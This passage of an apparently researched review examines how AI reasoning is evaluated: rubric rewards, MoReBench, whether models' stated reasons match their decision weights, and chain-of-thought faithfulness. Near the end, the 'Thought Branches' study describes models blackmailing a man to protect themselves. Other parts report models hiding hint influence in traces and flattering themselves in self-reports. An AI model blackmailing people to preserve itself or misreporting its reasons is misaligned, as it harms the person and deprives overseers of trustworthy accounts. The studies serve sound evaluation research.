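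The researchers say ProRubric stays below the untrained model because it still adds up its groups. If so, removing that sum should help, but the two versions with nothing to add up, one with a single group and one with a single overall score, reached only 36.9 and 36.7. That left about 17 of the 28 lost points unrecovered. The single-group version was at a disadvantage because all eight answers to a question got the same reward in about two thirds of cases, and the model learned nothing from them. No such problem was reported for the overall-score version, which did no better. In science, the two methods that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the content of the criteria mattered there as well.

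Another experiment tested the earlier explanation almost directly. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to respond to what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose under all three scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
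| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding a missing criterion helped about as much as grouping the original ones, and doing both helped more than either alone. The explanations are therefore compatible. A sum lets minor extras make up for an important failure, and an incomplete rubric leaves some failures unpenalized. Liu and colleagues point out that the added criterion is nearly the same as their measure of appropriateness, so some of the gain from adding it was to be expected. Even with both changes, the model stayed ten points or more below where it started.

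The added criterion also worked mainly by discouraging length. The training judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric raised that share to 82%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. Under every reward the researchers tested, with or without this criterion, removing the key advice lowered an answer's score by an average of 2.2 points or less out of 100.

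## Grading moral reasoning by the considerations it names

A medical rubric can give points for the right dose, but moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. Some researchers therefore grade a model's reasoning and accept either conclusion, so the score depends almost entirely on what the criteria require of the reasoning.

### How MoReBench works

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most ambitious tests of this kind. It contains 1,000 scenarios, most of which end in a choice between two actions. In 59% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it makes the decision itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria.

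Rubric weights run from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental, and fewer than one in ten criteria have a negative weight. The experts also assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions. "Identifying" (39% of criteria) covers finding the relevant considerations, and "logical process" (24%) covers explaining how they interact. The other three are clear process, helpful outcome and harmless outcome.

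The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agrees with expert labels about as well as a second expert does. The score is the share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs, that the text handles correctly, either by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a negative one. Chiu and colleagues scored reasoning traces and final answers separately for 14 models on 500 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each satisfied:

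| Text scored | Identifying | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answers | 68.9 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 77.8 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, answers | 61.2 | 65.7 | 55.1 | 67.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, answers | 71.6 | 74.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, answers | 76.0 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| All 14 models, answers | 68.9 | 72.1 | 64.9 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
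| All 14 models, traces | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

Logical process has the lowest average in both traces and answers. Chiu and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and programming has not fully carried over to moral reasoning. They base this mainly on the traces, but developers of closed models such as Gemini usually provide summaries instead of the original traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 overall on its traces and 74.3 on its answers, so its low trace score may reflect the summarising more than the reasoning.

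### Length and model size

A second score, MoReBench-Hard, corrects for the advantage of longer texts by dividing a model's average score by its average length in characters and multiplying by 1,000. GPT-5's traces scored 61.3 at 3,895 characters, which becomes 15.7. Claude Opus 4.1's scored 50.9 at 1,272 characters, which becomes 40.0, the highest corrected score. The correction is so strong that length largely determines the result. In each of the five model families that came in several sizes, the corrected score ranks the models exactly in order of trace length, with the shortest first.

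This affects the benchmark's best-known finding, that bigger models do not reason better about morality. The largest model had the best traces in none of the five families before the correction and in four after it. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and take the reversal as support. But the largest models in those four families wrote the shortest traces, so the correction would have favoured them anyway. The largest model's final answers ranked first in two families even without a correction.

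The scores had little relation to results on four other benchmarks, which cover user preference, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for traces and from −0.12 to 0.43 for answers. With only 14 models, even a correlation of 0.43 could be due to chance, but a moderate relationship is also possible.

### Listing without integrating

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, object that this kind of scoring may reward models for listing considerations without integrating them and may penalise reasoning that a model leaves implicit. They also argue that the length correction favours minimal answers that meet the rubric without showing how the model reached its view. Their position paper reports no experiment, but readers can check the objection against one of MoReBench's published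 rubrics.

In this scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on to the summit. The team's physiologist, Maya, hopes to collect data there that could help treat oxygen deprivation, and this is the season's last chance. But Alex, the most reliable climber, is showing mild confusion, and a rescue would be nearly impossible. The rubric has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51. Sorted by what an answer has to do to satisfy them, they divide as follows:

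| What the answer has to do | Criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Name a fact, an issue or a consequence | 13 | 31 |
| Balance one value against another | 2 | 6 |
| State a conclusion | 1 | 3 |
| Connect the conclusion to the reasons or values | 2 | 5 |
| Avoid a harmful or overly categorical claim | 2 | 6 |

An answer that lists every consideration and stops there gets 37 of the 51 points, or 73%. Adding "the team should turn back", with no explanation, raises the score to 78%, about the same as the highest average of any of the 14 models. One of the two balancing criteria requires the answer to weigh at least two competing values, such as research success and a colleague's well-being. The sentence "the value of the research must be balanced against Alex's safety" would probably satisfy both criteria, although it does not indicate which value matters more. That would bring the score to 90%,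 whether the answer recommended turning back or pushing on.

Only the two criteria about connecting the conclusion to the reasons could reveal that a response lists considerations without weighing them, and they carry 5 points. A response earns 3 points for noting that Maya seems to want to continue, which is explicit in the scenario.

The dimension labels do not distinguish listing considerations from integrating them either. Each of this rubric's seven logical-process criteria requires only a single implication, such as the loss of grant funding if the team turns back. Both balancing criteria are labelled "identifying". A low score for logical process may therefore mean only that a model left out some of the consequences the expert had in mind.

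The rubric also penalises selective reasoning, much as checklists penalised experienced doctors. Suppose a model answers: "Confusion at this altitude can turn fatal within hours, and a rescue would be nearly impossible. No data are worth that risk, so the team should turn back." This answer gives a decisive reason, but even on a generous reading it earns only 23 points, or 45%. The length correction has the opposite effect because the published formula has no upper limit, so a model that averaged 45 with answers this short would get a corrected score of nearly 300.

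This is one rubric out of 1,000, and another reader might sort a few of its criteria differently. But a second published example supports the same conclusion. In a scenario about a chess academy, a logical-process criterion requires the model to consider that students with stunted thinking will do worse in tournaments. The judge credited GPT-5-mini's trace, which mentions that coaches worry about critical thinking and that a championship is near, but never states that the students would play worse.

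Evidence also supports the other half of the objection. Claude Opus 4.1's traces satisfied 32.3% of the criteria for helpful outcomes, but its answers satisfied 67.4%. In one trace, the model listed some considerations and noted that it should provide a balanced analysis with practical solutions. The judge marked the trace down for offering no actionable steps, though the model can reasonably leave those for the answer.

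Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics could distinguish good reasoning from bad. Experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality arguments for 30 scenarios, and the scores differed significantly. But for the low-quality arguments, the experts were instructed to ignore important considerations and to connect the rest only minimally to the conclusion, so the missing considerations alone could explain the lower scores. As with the essay scorers, a better test would keep the considerations and damage only the reasoning.

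The high-quality arguments, each about 500 words, averaged only 0.53, and equally careful arguments for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. Several models scored higher across the benchmark. Either those models reason better than the philosophers, which this comparison can't show, or the rubrics reward something other than the quality of an argument.

### Models that write their own rubrics

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench underestimates models. They had 13 models write their own rubrics for the 500 public dilemmas, using the benchmark's instructions. In a separate comparison on 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria by weight, while its ordinary answers scored 70.9%. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, the figures were 81.2% and 54.4%.

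Models can list many considerations that they leave out of their answers. But if a model with 3 billion parameters can list nearly as many as a frontier model, listing them is poor evidence of moral judgment.

Zhu and Lazar next looked at the wording of the philosophers' criteria. MoReBench's instructions say that a criterion should apply to most good answers, not just to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 reviewed all 11,450 criteria against this standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the proposed changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and every model's score rose:

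| Model | Original criteria | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

Some of the original criteria were narrow. One required an answer to describe the bad precedent set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires an answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and consider the user's reasons for hesitating. A good answer could easily omit the point about precedent, so low scores on such narrow criteria are weak evidence of poor reasoning.

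High scores on the rewritten criteria are weak evidence of good reasoning. Five models that scored between 52% and 59% on the original criteria scored between 94% and 97% on the rewritten ones. A criterion that almost every answer meets can't distinguish a model that weighs considerations from one that only mentions them. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can weigh conflicting considerations, but they acknowledge that rubrics cannot yet test whether a recommendation is consistent with that weighing.

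Zhu and Lazar's own examples show that stricter criteria can detect the difference between mentioning a consideration and weighing it. In a dilemma about whether to retract a scientific paper that nobody can reproduce, one answer met a model-written criterion for acknowledging the legal risks but failed a philosopher's criterion that also required it to explain how those risks affected the reasoning. Another answer passed a criterion for explaining how it weighed competing considerations but failed one that required it to show how its conclusion followed from them. Zhu and Lazar regard such added requirements as one reason the human criteria are too hard to satisfy, but the requirements also prevent an answer from earning points just by mentioning a consideration.

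Models do not necessarily write weaker criteria than philosophers do for connecting reasoning to a conclusion. Across 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. About 14% of the model-only criteria were about connecting reasoning to a conclusion, compared with 4% of the philosopher-only criteria.

Another way to discourage listing is to deduct points for surplus items. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave models the premises of a published philosophical argument and asked for its conclusion, or the reverse. The F1 score they used falls when a model misses a correct item or adds a wrong one. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and all did worse at recovering conclusions than premises. Models often lost points by offering three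 to six conclusions when only one was correct. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give raised its score on premise questions from 0.51 to 0.66, so the penalty partly measured whether a model had guessed the expected format.

### Changing a detail to see whether the verdict moves

None of these scores shows whether a consideration affected the decision. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications. According to Kierans and colleagues, the review found that evaluations of justifications usually rely on surface checks or subjective ratings, and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

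Chiu and colleagues replaced the traces of three models with arguments written by experts. The models changed their choice at most 10% of the time when the argument favoured the action they had already chosen, and 81 to 92% of the time when it favoured the other action. The text of a trace can therefore strongly influence the decision. But each argument included a clear recommendation, so the models may have followed that regardless of the considerations that came before it.

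A more informative test is to change the scenario itself and check whether the model's judgment changes. Zhu and Lazar did not do this, but Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did so with 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then made one of three changes: explicitly stating the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Each model answered every version 60 times, with the wording and the order of the options varied.

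Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. How often a model broke rules in the original dilemmas did not predict how much its verdicts shifted. Verdicts from newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than those from their predecessors, while verdicts from newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, making the victims family members had the largest effect, at 12 points. For most models, explicitly stating the benefit had the largest effect.

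These shifts are close to decision weights, although comparing several considerations at once requires a regression over many cases. But two of the changes add emphasis without altering the outcome, so a model that changes its verdict when the benefit is spelled out may have overlooked the benefit before, or may be giving too much weight to whatever the text stresses. The study also measured only verdicts, so it can't show whether the models' stated reasons would have changed too.

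A larger shift in a model's judgment is not always better. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A tester therefore has to change irrelevant details as well, to separate the effect of the moral consideration from the effect of changing the text at all.

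## Comparing the reasons models give with the factors that move their choices

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match its decision weights by estimating the weights from many of its choices, then asking the model what mattered and comparing its answer with the estimates.

### Recovering decision weights from choices

Market researchers have long done the first half of this with conjoint analysis, which works much like policy capturing but uses products instead of cases. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) credits Green and Rao with introducing the method to marketing. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) fits a similar statistical model to language models' choices between profiles in an immigration experiment.

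In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni examined both the reasons models give and the factors that move their choices. They wrote 500 problems, each a choice between two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option is better than the other on at least one attribute, so there is always a trade-off. The same ratings appear in three themes, which are drugs, public policy and software. In the drugs theme, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model has to choose the drug that will most improve patients' outcomes over five years.

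Each problem has four versions, which vary the order of the attributes and which option is labelled A. Each model answered every version three times. Each answer had to be a single line giving the model's choice and the one attribute that mattered most, such as "A. Safety."

For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni used the choices on 400 problems to fit a logistic regression, which finds the decision weights that make those choices most probable. On each of the other 100 problems, kept for testing, an attribute's contribution is its decision weight multiplied by the difference between the two options' ratings on that attribute. The recovered driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the model chose.

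The weights they report for Qwen3-14B on policy questions show how this works. The paper gives them as shares of the total, which is enough to tell which way the model leans but not how strongly. The ratings below are invented, in the benchmark's format:

| Attribute | Weight share | Policy A | Policy B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.399 | High | Medium | +1 | +0.399 |
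| Compliance | 0.223 | Low | High | −2 | −0.446 |
| Safety | 0.216 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of implementation | 0.162 | High | Medium | +1 | +0.162 |

The contributions add up to +0.115, so the regression predicts A. The recovered driver is effectiveness if the model chooses A and compliance if it chooses B. A reply of "A. Compliance." would count as a mismatch, because compliance was the main reason against A.

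### How often the named attribute matched

Freedman and Toni tested four small or medium-sized models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended thinking. The regression correctly predicted the models' choices on the test problems 80.4% of the time. Predictions that gave all four attributes equal weight were noticeably less accurate, so the models did weight some attributes more than others. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one the regression identified as most influential only 61.0% of the time.

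The models did not name attributes arbitrarily. In two control versions of the drugs theme, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these irrelevant attributes in at most 0.3% of their answers, and the regression identified them as the driver in at most 1.6%.

Whether 61% is a good result depends on what a model could score without any information about its own priorities. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets a standard of proof for the related claim that language models can explain people's decisions. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. To credit a model with explaining, researchers must specify what the explanation is supposed to track, rule out weaker systems that would pass the same test,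 use evidence suited to that target, and limit the claim to the setting they tested. One weaker system Wang describes predicts the choice and then makes up a reason for it. For example, it could attribute someone's refusal of a gamble to loss aversion just because textbooks do.

A system that made its choice and then named at random one of the attributes favouring it would do well on Freedman and Toni's test, because often only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option. If the benchmark's ratings were drawn evenly, the system would name the attribute that the test identifies as the driver about 59% of the time if it always chose the option with more advantages, and about 77% if its choices were unrelated to the number of advantages. The models' overall match rate of 61% is therefore no evidence that they know anything about what drove a choice beyond which attributes support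 it.

Individual models differ a lot, however. The table shows how often the named attribute matched the driver, first without thinking and then with it:

| Model | Drugs | Policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% → 72% | 80% → 85% | 62% → 77% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% → 60% | 55% → 75% | 37% → 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 63% | 70% → 79% | 59% → 65% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 53% → 42% | 66% → 46% | 50% → 43% |

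On policy questions, GPT-5-mini did better than it would have by naming attributes at random. GPT-5-nano scored only 37% on software, so it probably often named an attribute on which its chosen option was no better than the other.

Thinking raised the match for three of the models in every theme and lowered it for Ministral. These results aren't directly comparable, because "thinking" meant raising the reasoning effort from minimal to low for the GPT-5 models but switching to a separately trained version for Ministral. The regression also predicted that version's choices less accurately, at about 65% instead of 76 to 79%, so the drivers recovered for it are less reliable, and some of the extra mismatches may come from errors in the regression.

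Freedman and Toni also had the same model rate how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, in a fresh session, without asking it to make a choice. These ratings were more consistent between versions of a problem, but the top-rated attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, no more often than before.

### Making an attribute equal in both options

If the regression has found the attribute that drives a choice, removing it should change the choice more often than removing another. Freedman and Toni tested this by occlusion. In one version, they set an attribute to medium for both options, so it could no longer favour either one, and left the other ratings alone. In the invented policy problem, doing this to effectiveness would move the total from +0.115 to −0.284, and the regression would then predict B. Doing it to compliance would only strengthen the case for A.

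Equalising effectiveness changed Qwen3-14B's choice on policy in 46.0% of cases and the attribute it named in 51.3%. For Ministral on software, equalising reliability changed 38.0% of choices and 56.2% of named attributes. A separate problem, about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks, had six attributes, and the effects depended on which one was equalised. GPT-5-mini's choice changed in 9 to 24% of cases and its named attribute in 17 to 43%. The ranges for Qwen3-14B were nearly the same.

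Freedman and Toni take this as a sign that stated reasons are less stable than choices. However, a model that reported its reasons accurately would also change them more often than its choices. If it had given effectiveness as its reason, it should give a different one once the options are equally effective, but it may still choose the same option because of its other advantages.

A better test uses only the 314 cases, across three combinations of model and theme, in which the attribute the model named differed from the recovered driver. Equalising the recovered driver changed the choice in 59.6% of these cases, and equalising the named attribute changed it in 30.6%. Deleting each one from the problem instead gave similar figures, 59.2% and 36.0%. So when the two differed, the regression was usually a better guide to what would change the model's choice.

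Part of the 30.6% may be noise. Across all the models, two answers to the same problem gave different choices about 27% of the time when only the order, the labels or the random sample differed. Noise can't explain why the regression's attribute had twice the effect.

### What a mismatch can mean

The simplest reading of a mismatch is that the model gave a false report. Many of these false reports must be systematic. If they were only random slips, taking the attribute a model named most often across all 12 answers to a problem should remove many of them, but that attribute still matched the driver only 57.2% of the time. By comparison, the model's most common choice matched the regression's prediction 87.0% of the time.

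The regression could also misidentify the driver because it assumes that the effects of different factors add together. If safety affects a model's choice only when a drug falls below some minimum, the regression will give safety a moderate weight everywhere and underestimate its effect in the cases where it was decisive. To check for this, Freedman and Toni fitted a more flexible statistical model that can treat each combination of differences separately. It identified the same driver as the simple regression in 92.5% of cases. The flexible model starts from a simpler one and departs from it only where the data are strong enough, so it may miss some interactions, but interactions seem unlikely to account for most of the 39% mismatch.

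In some mismatches, the attribute the model names contributes almost as much as the driver. Qwen3-14B's weight shares for compliance and safety on policy questions are 0.223 and 0.216. If both favour the chosen policy by one level and no other attribute does, compliance is the driver by a margin of 0.007, and a model that names safety is marked wrong. Even the order of the two is uncertain, because equalising safety had a slightly larger effect than equalising compliance in the occlusion test. Freedman and Toni found fewer mismatches where the leading attribute had a larger lead. Scoring a report by how far the named attribute's contribution falls short of the largest would be fairer than counting every mismatch as equally wrong.

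The test asks for only one attribute, so it can't detect a model that lists several considerations and ignores most of them. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) comes closer to doing so. The study had models choose between hotels and give reasons, then compared how often the 35,223 reasons mentioned each attribute with how much that attribute changed the models' choices. The two agreed fairly well overall, with rank correlations ranging from 0.59 to 0.85 across the models.

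The exceptions went in both directions. One model mentioned a hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the total influence on choices. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% but appeared in at most 0.7% of reasons, and the number of reviews accounted for 9.4% but rarely came up. Brand is the clearest measured case of a consideration that a model mentions often but hardly uses. The 55% figure comes from a keyword count, though, so it presumably includes reasons that named the brand only to identify the hotel.

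### Reporting weights that researchers had chosen

Estimating a model's weights and checking its reports are easier when the right answer is known in advance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have particular weights. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each kind of decision had five attributes, and the researchers assigned a random weight between −100 and +100 to each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

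The training data contained 50 choices by each character but not the weights, which both models still learned well. When Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights from each model's new choices, the estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then showed each model a pair of options and asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice. They repeated this ten times per character, in separate sessions, and averaged the answers. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from choices:

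| Model and type of weight | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, weights instilled by training | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, weights instilled by training | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, its own weights for new characters | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, its own weights for new characters | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never learned these preferences, gave reports that correlated with the instilled weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a condo can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. The models that had learned the preferences could report something about their new priorities in numbers, even though nobody had trained them to do that.

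To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to about 0.75. The researchers note that the best result found for people reporting their own weights is around 0.80. But a correlation of 0.75 means the reports account for only a little over half of the variation in the weights, so a model could still be badly wrong about a particular attribute.

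The last two rows of the table matter more in practice, because developers rarely instil a model's priorities on purpose. The improvement carried over to 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on their existing assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. These results are harder to interpret because the weights were not random. A model could report them fairly well by guessing what anybody would assume about Jean Valjean, and the training may have made it better at expressing such guesses on the required scale. Having a different model predict the same weights would help to settle whether this happened.

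Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Training them to choose like Macbeth may have separately taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes. An accurate description would be useful either way to a user who only wants to know what the model will do. But if the two skills are separate, later training could change the model's choices without changing its description.

### Self-descriptions that fit any model

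Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used the kind of control that the cereal experiment lacks. They asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, covering problems such as discrimination, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a test. They then compared each model's predictions with its answers about AI systems in general and with other models' predictions about themselves. They tested 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

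One evaluation measured how often models give up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject. The other models' average rates correlated with Llama's actual rates at 0.37.

The results across all nine evaluations were similar:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own answer, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
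| Its own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself in particular did not. A model's predictions fitted its own behaviour hardly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Similarity between the models does not explain this, because on some of the evaluations most of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model.

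Models gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic AI agent. Where a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest improvement.

*Strangers to Themselves* and *Self-Interpretability* measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many situations, which is not a decision weight. A model could correctly report that it weighs safety above cost and still be unable to predict how often it gives in to an insistent user. Plunkett and colleagues also chose the weights at random, so generic knowledge about models gave no advantage. Ordinary models have mostly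 similar priorities, so a generic description of one may be fairly accurate without containing any self-knowledge. That description is likely to be wrong where a model is unusual, which is where a user would most need an accurate report.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so a model could end up describing how it used to act. Anyone who trains a model to report its decision weights therefore has to measure the weights again afterwards.

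The same problem could arise in rubric training. A criterion might give points for stating which consideration mattered most, but a judge that reads a single answer can't check that statement against the model's other choices. A model could earn the points by giving the explanation any sensible adviser would give, while the same training changed how much each consideration actually affected its choices.

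### No measurements before and after rubric training

No published study appears to have compared a model's stated reasons with its decision weights before and after rubric training. *QUBRIC* (2026) tracks how rubric training changes the kinds of criteria a model meets. In one run, the model met many more of the criteria about reasoning on new questions, but the share of criteria about staying within scope that it met fell by 30 percentage points. These results help diagnose a rubric, but they don't show whether the facts in the model's reasoning had more or less effect on its conclusions.

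Freedman and Toni tested finished models, so their results can't show what causes a mismatch between the reasons a model gives and the factors that move its choices. In GPT-5-mini, a mismatch could come from rubric rewards, another stage of training, or imitating how people justify their choices. Running their benchmark on one model at two points in its training would take about 6,000 short answers per theme at each point, far fewer than a single pass of Gunjal and colleagues' medical training would produce.

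## Testing whether the steps in a reasoning trace affect the answer

Freedman and Toni worked out what influenced a model's choices by varying the options in the question. When a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, researchers can also change the trace. If a sentence about safety contributed to a recommendation, removing the sentence or reversing its meaning should sometimes change the recommendation.

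A trace can mislead readers by leaving out a factor that influenced the answer, or by mentioning one that didn't. The best-known experiments test for omissions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, but the explanations never mentioned the position. In a later study that put a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

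Hint experiments start from a factor known to have changed the answer, so they can't detect considerations that a trace mentions but that don't affect the answer. Whether a trace discloses an influence is also a separate question from whether writing the trace affects the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, gave misleading hints to eight models and tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. In some models, traces that never acknowledged the hint still moved the model towards the hinted answer. In others, the trace acknowledged the hint, but the answer was already highly probable before the trace began, so writing it changed little.

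### Editing, blocking and cutting off a trace

Suppose a model writes six sentences about the hospital's two drugs and then recommends drug A, although its fourth sentence says A is less safe. In the simplest test, researchers delete the fourth sentence and have the model answer again many times. In a corruption test, they replace the sentence with a false one, such as "drug A is safer". In mathematics, they usually change a number.

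The rest of the trace matters in both tests. If the experimenter keeps the original fifth sentence and it contains the phrase "despite the safety concern", the deleted point is still in the trace. If the model rewrites everything after the edit, it may reintroduce the point.

Blocking attention leaves the text alone. A language model produces each word by drawing on earlier words through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can cut the connections between the answer and the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure the effect as:

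effect of the trace = D( p(answer | question, trace) ‖ p(answer | question) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A small value means the model would have given similar answers from the question alone.

In a check on science questions with hints, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, compared with 54% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, but blocking the trace affected Qwen3-8B less. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased. However, a model that openly follows a hint can still find the hint in the question when its trace is blocked, so its answer need not change. The measure may have accurately reflected the trace's influence on the answer, even though it didn't track how honest the model was about the hint.

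In early answering, researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. If the model already recommends A with 95% probability after the first sentence, and the probability stays there after each later sentence, the discussion of safety in the fourth sentence probably made no difference. Researchers can also avoid interrupting the model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations.

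Researchers call a sentence "decorative" if it has little or no effect on the answer. The consideration it mentions can still have decision weight. The safety data are also in the question, where the model can use them directly, so deleting the sentence about them might change nothing even though worse data would change the recommendation. A tester has to change the question to measure the decision weight. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses deletions to check whether the clinical concepts a model cites affect its answers.

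### Results on judgment tasks

Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly chose tasks where written reasoning was known to help little, including common-sense questions and law school admission tests. They compared each model's answer before and after it wrote a trace. The answer changed in 25% of cases for ordinary instruction-tuned models, 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, and 65% for smaller models trained to imitate a stronger model's traces.

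A trace can have an effect even when the answer stays the same, because a reason can make an option less likely without changing which one the model chooses, as in the hospital example. The step-by-step probabilities can reveal such shifts. They were mostly flat for instruction-tuned models, but they changed clearly for one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, even when its answer didn't.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions that have no answer key. In one scenario, a model can blackmail a man named Kyle, apparently to protect itself, by threatening to expose his affair. The researchers took 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model rewrite the trace from that point 100 times, then compared the outcomes with and without the sentence's idea.

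Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect. Removing the idea shifted the outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be about 2 to 4 percentage points in an evenly balanced choice between two options. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, as expected, since a plan to email Kyle is already close to a decision. The stated reason clearly did little to move the decision, but the threat to the model may still have influenced it, because the scenario never changed.

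Some considerations mentioned in a reasoning trace do affect the answer. In the same study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified strongly lowered the chance of an interview, and sentences about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. The researchers had picked prompts on which the model's decision varied, so these decisions were relatively easy to change.

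Conflict between considerations may make individual sentences matter more. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. On ordinary film reviews, GPT-5.4's verdict of positive or negative changed after 0.1% of deletions. They then invented tasks, including reviews that praised one aspect of a film and criticised another. The table shows how often a deletion changed the answer:

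| Invented task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear cue | 8% | 3% | 18% |
| Conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% |
| Several features | 7% | 11% | 35% |
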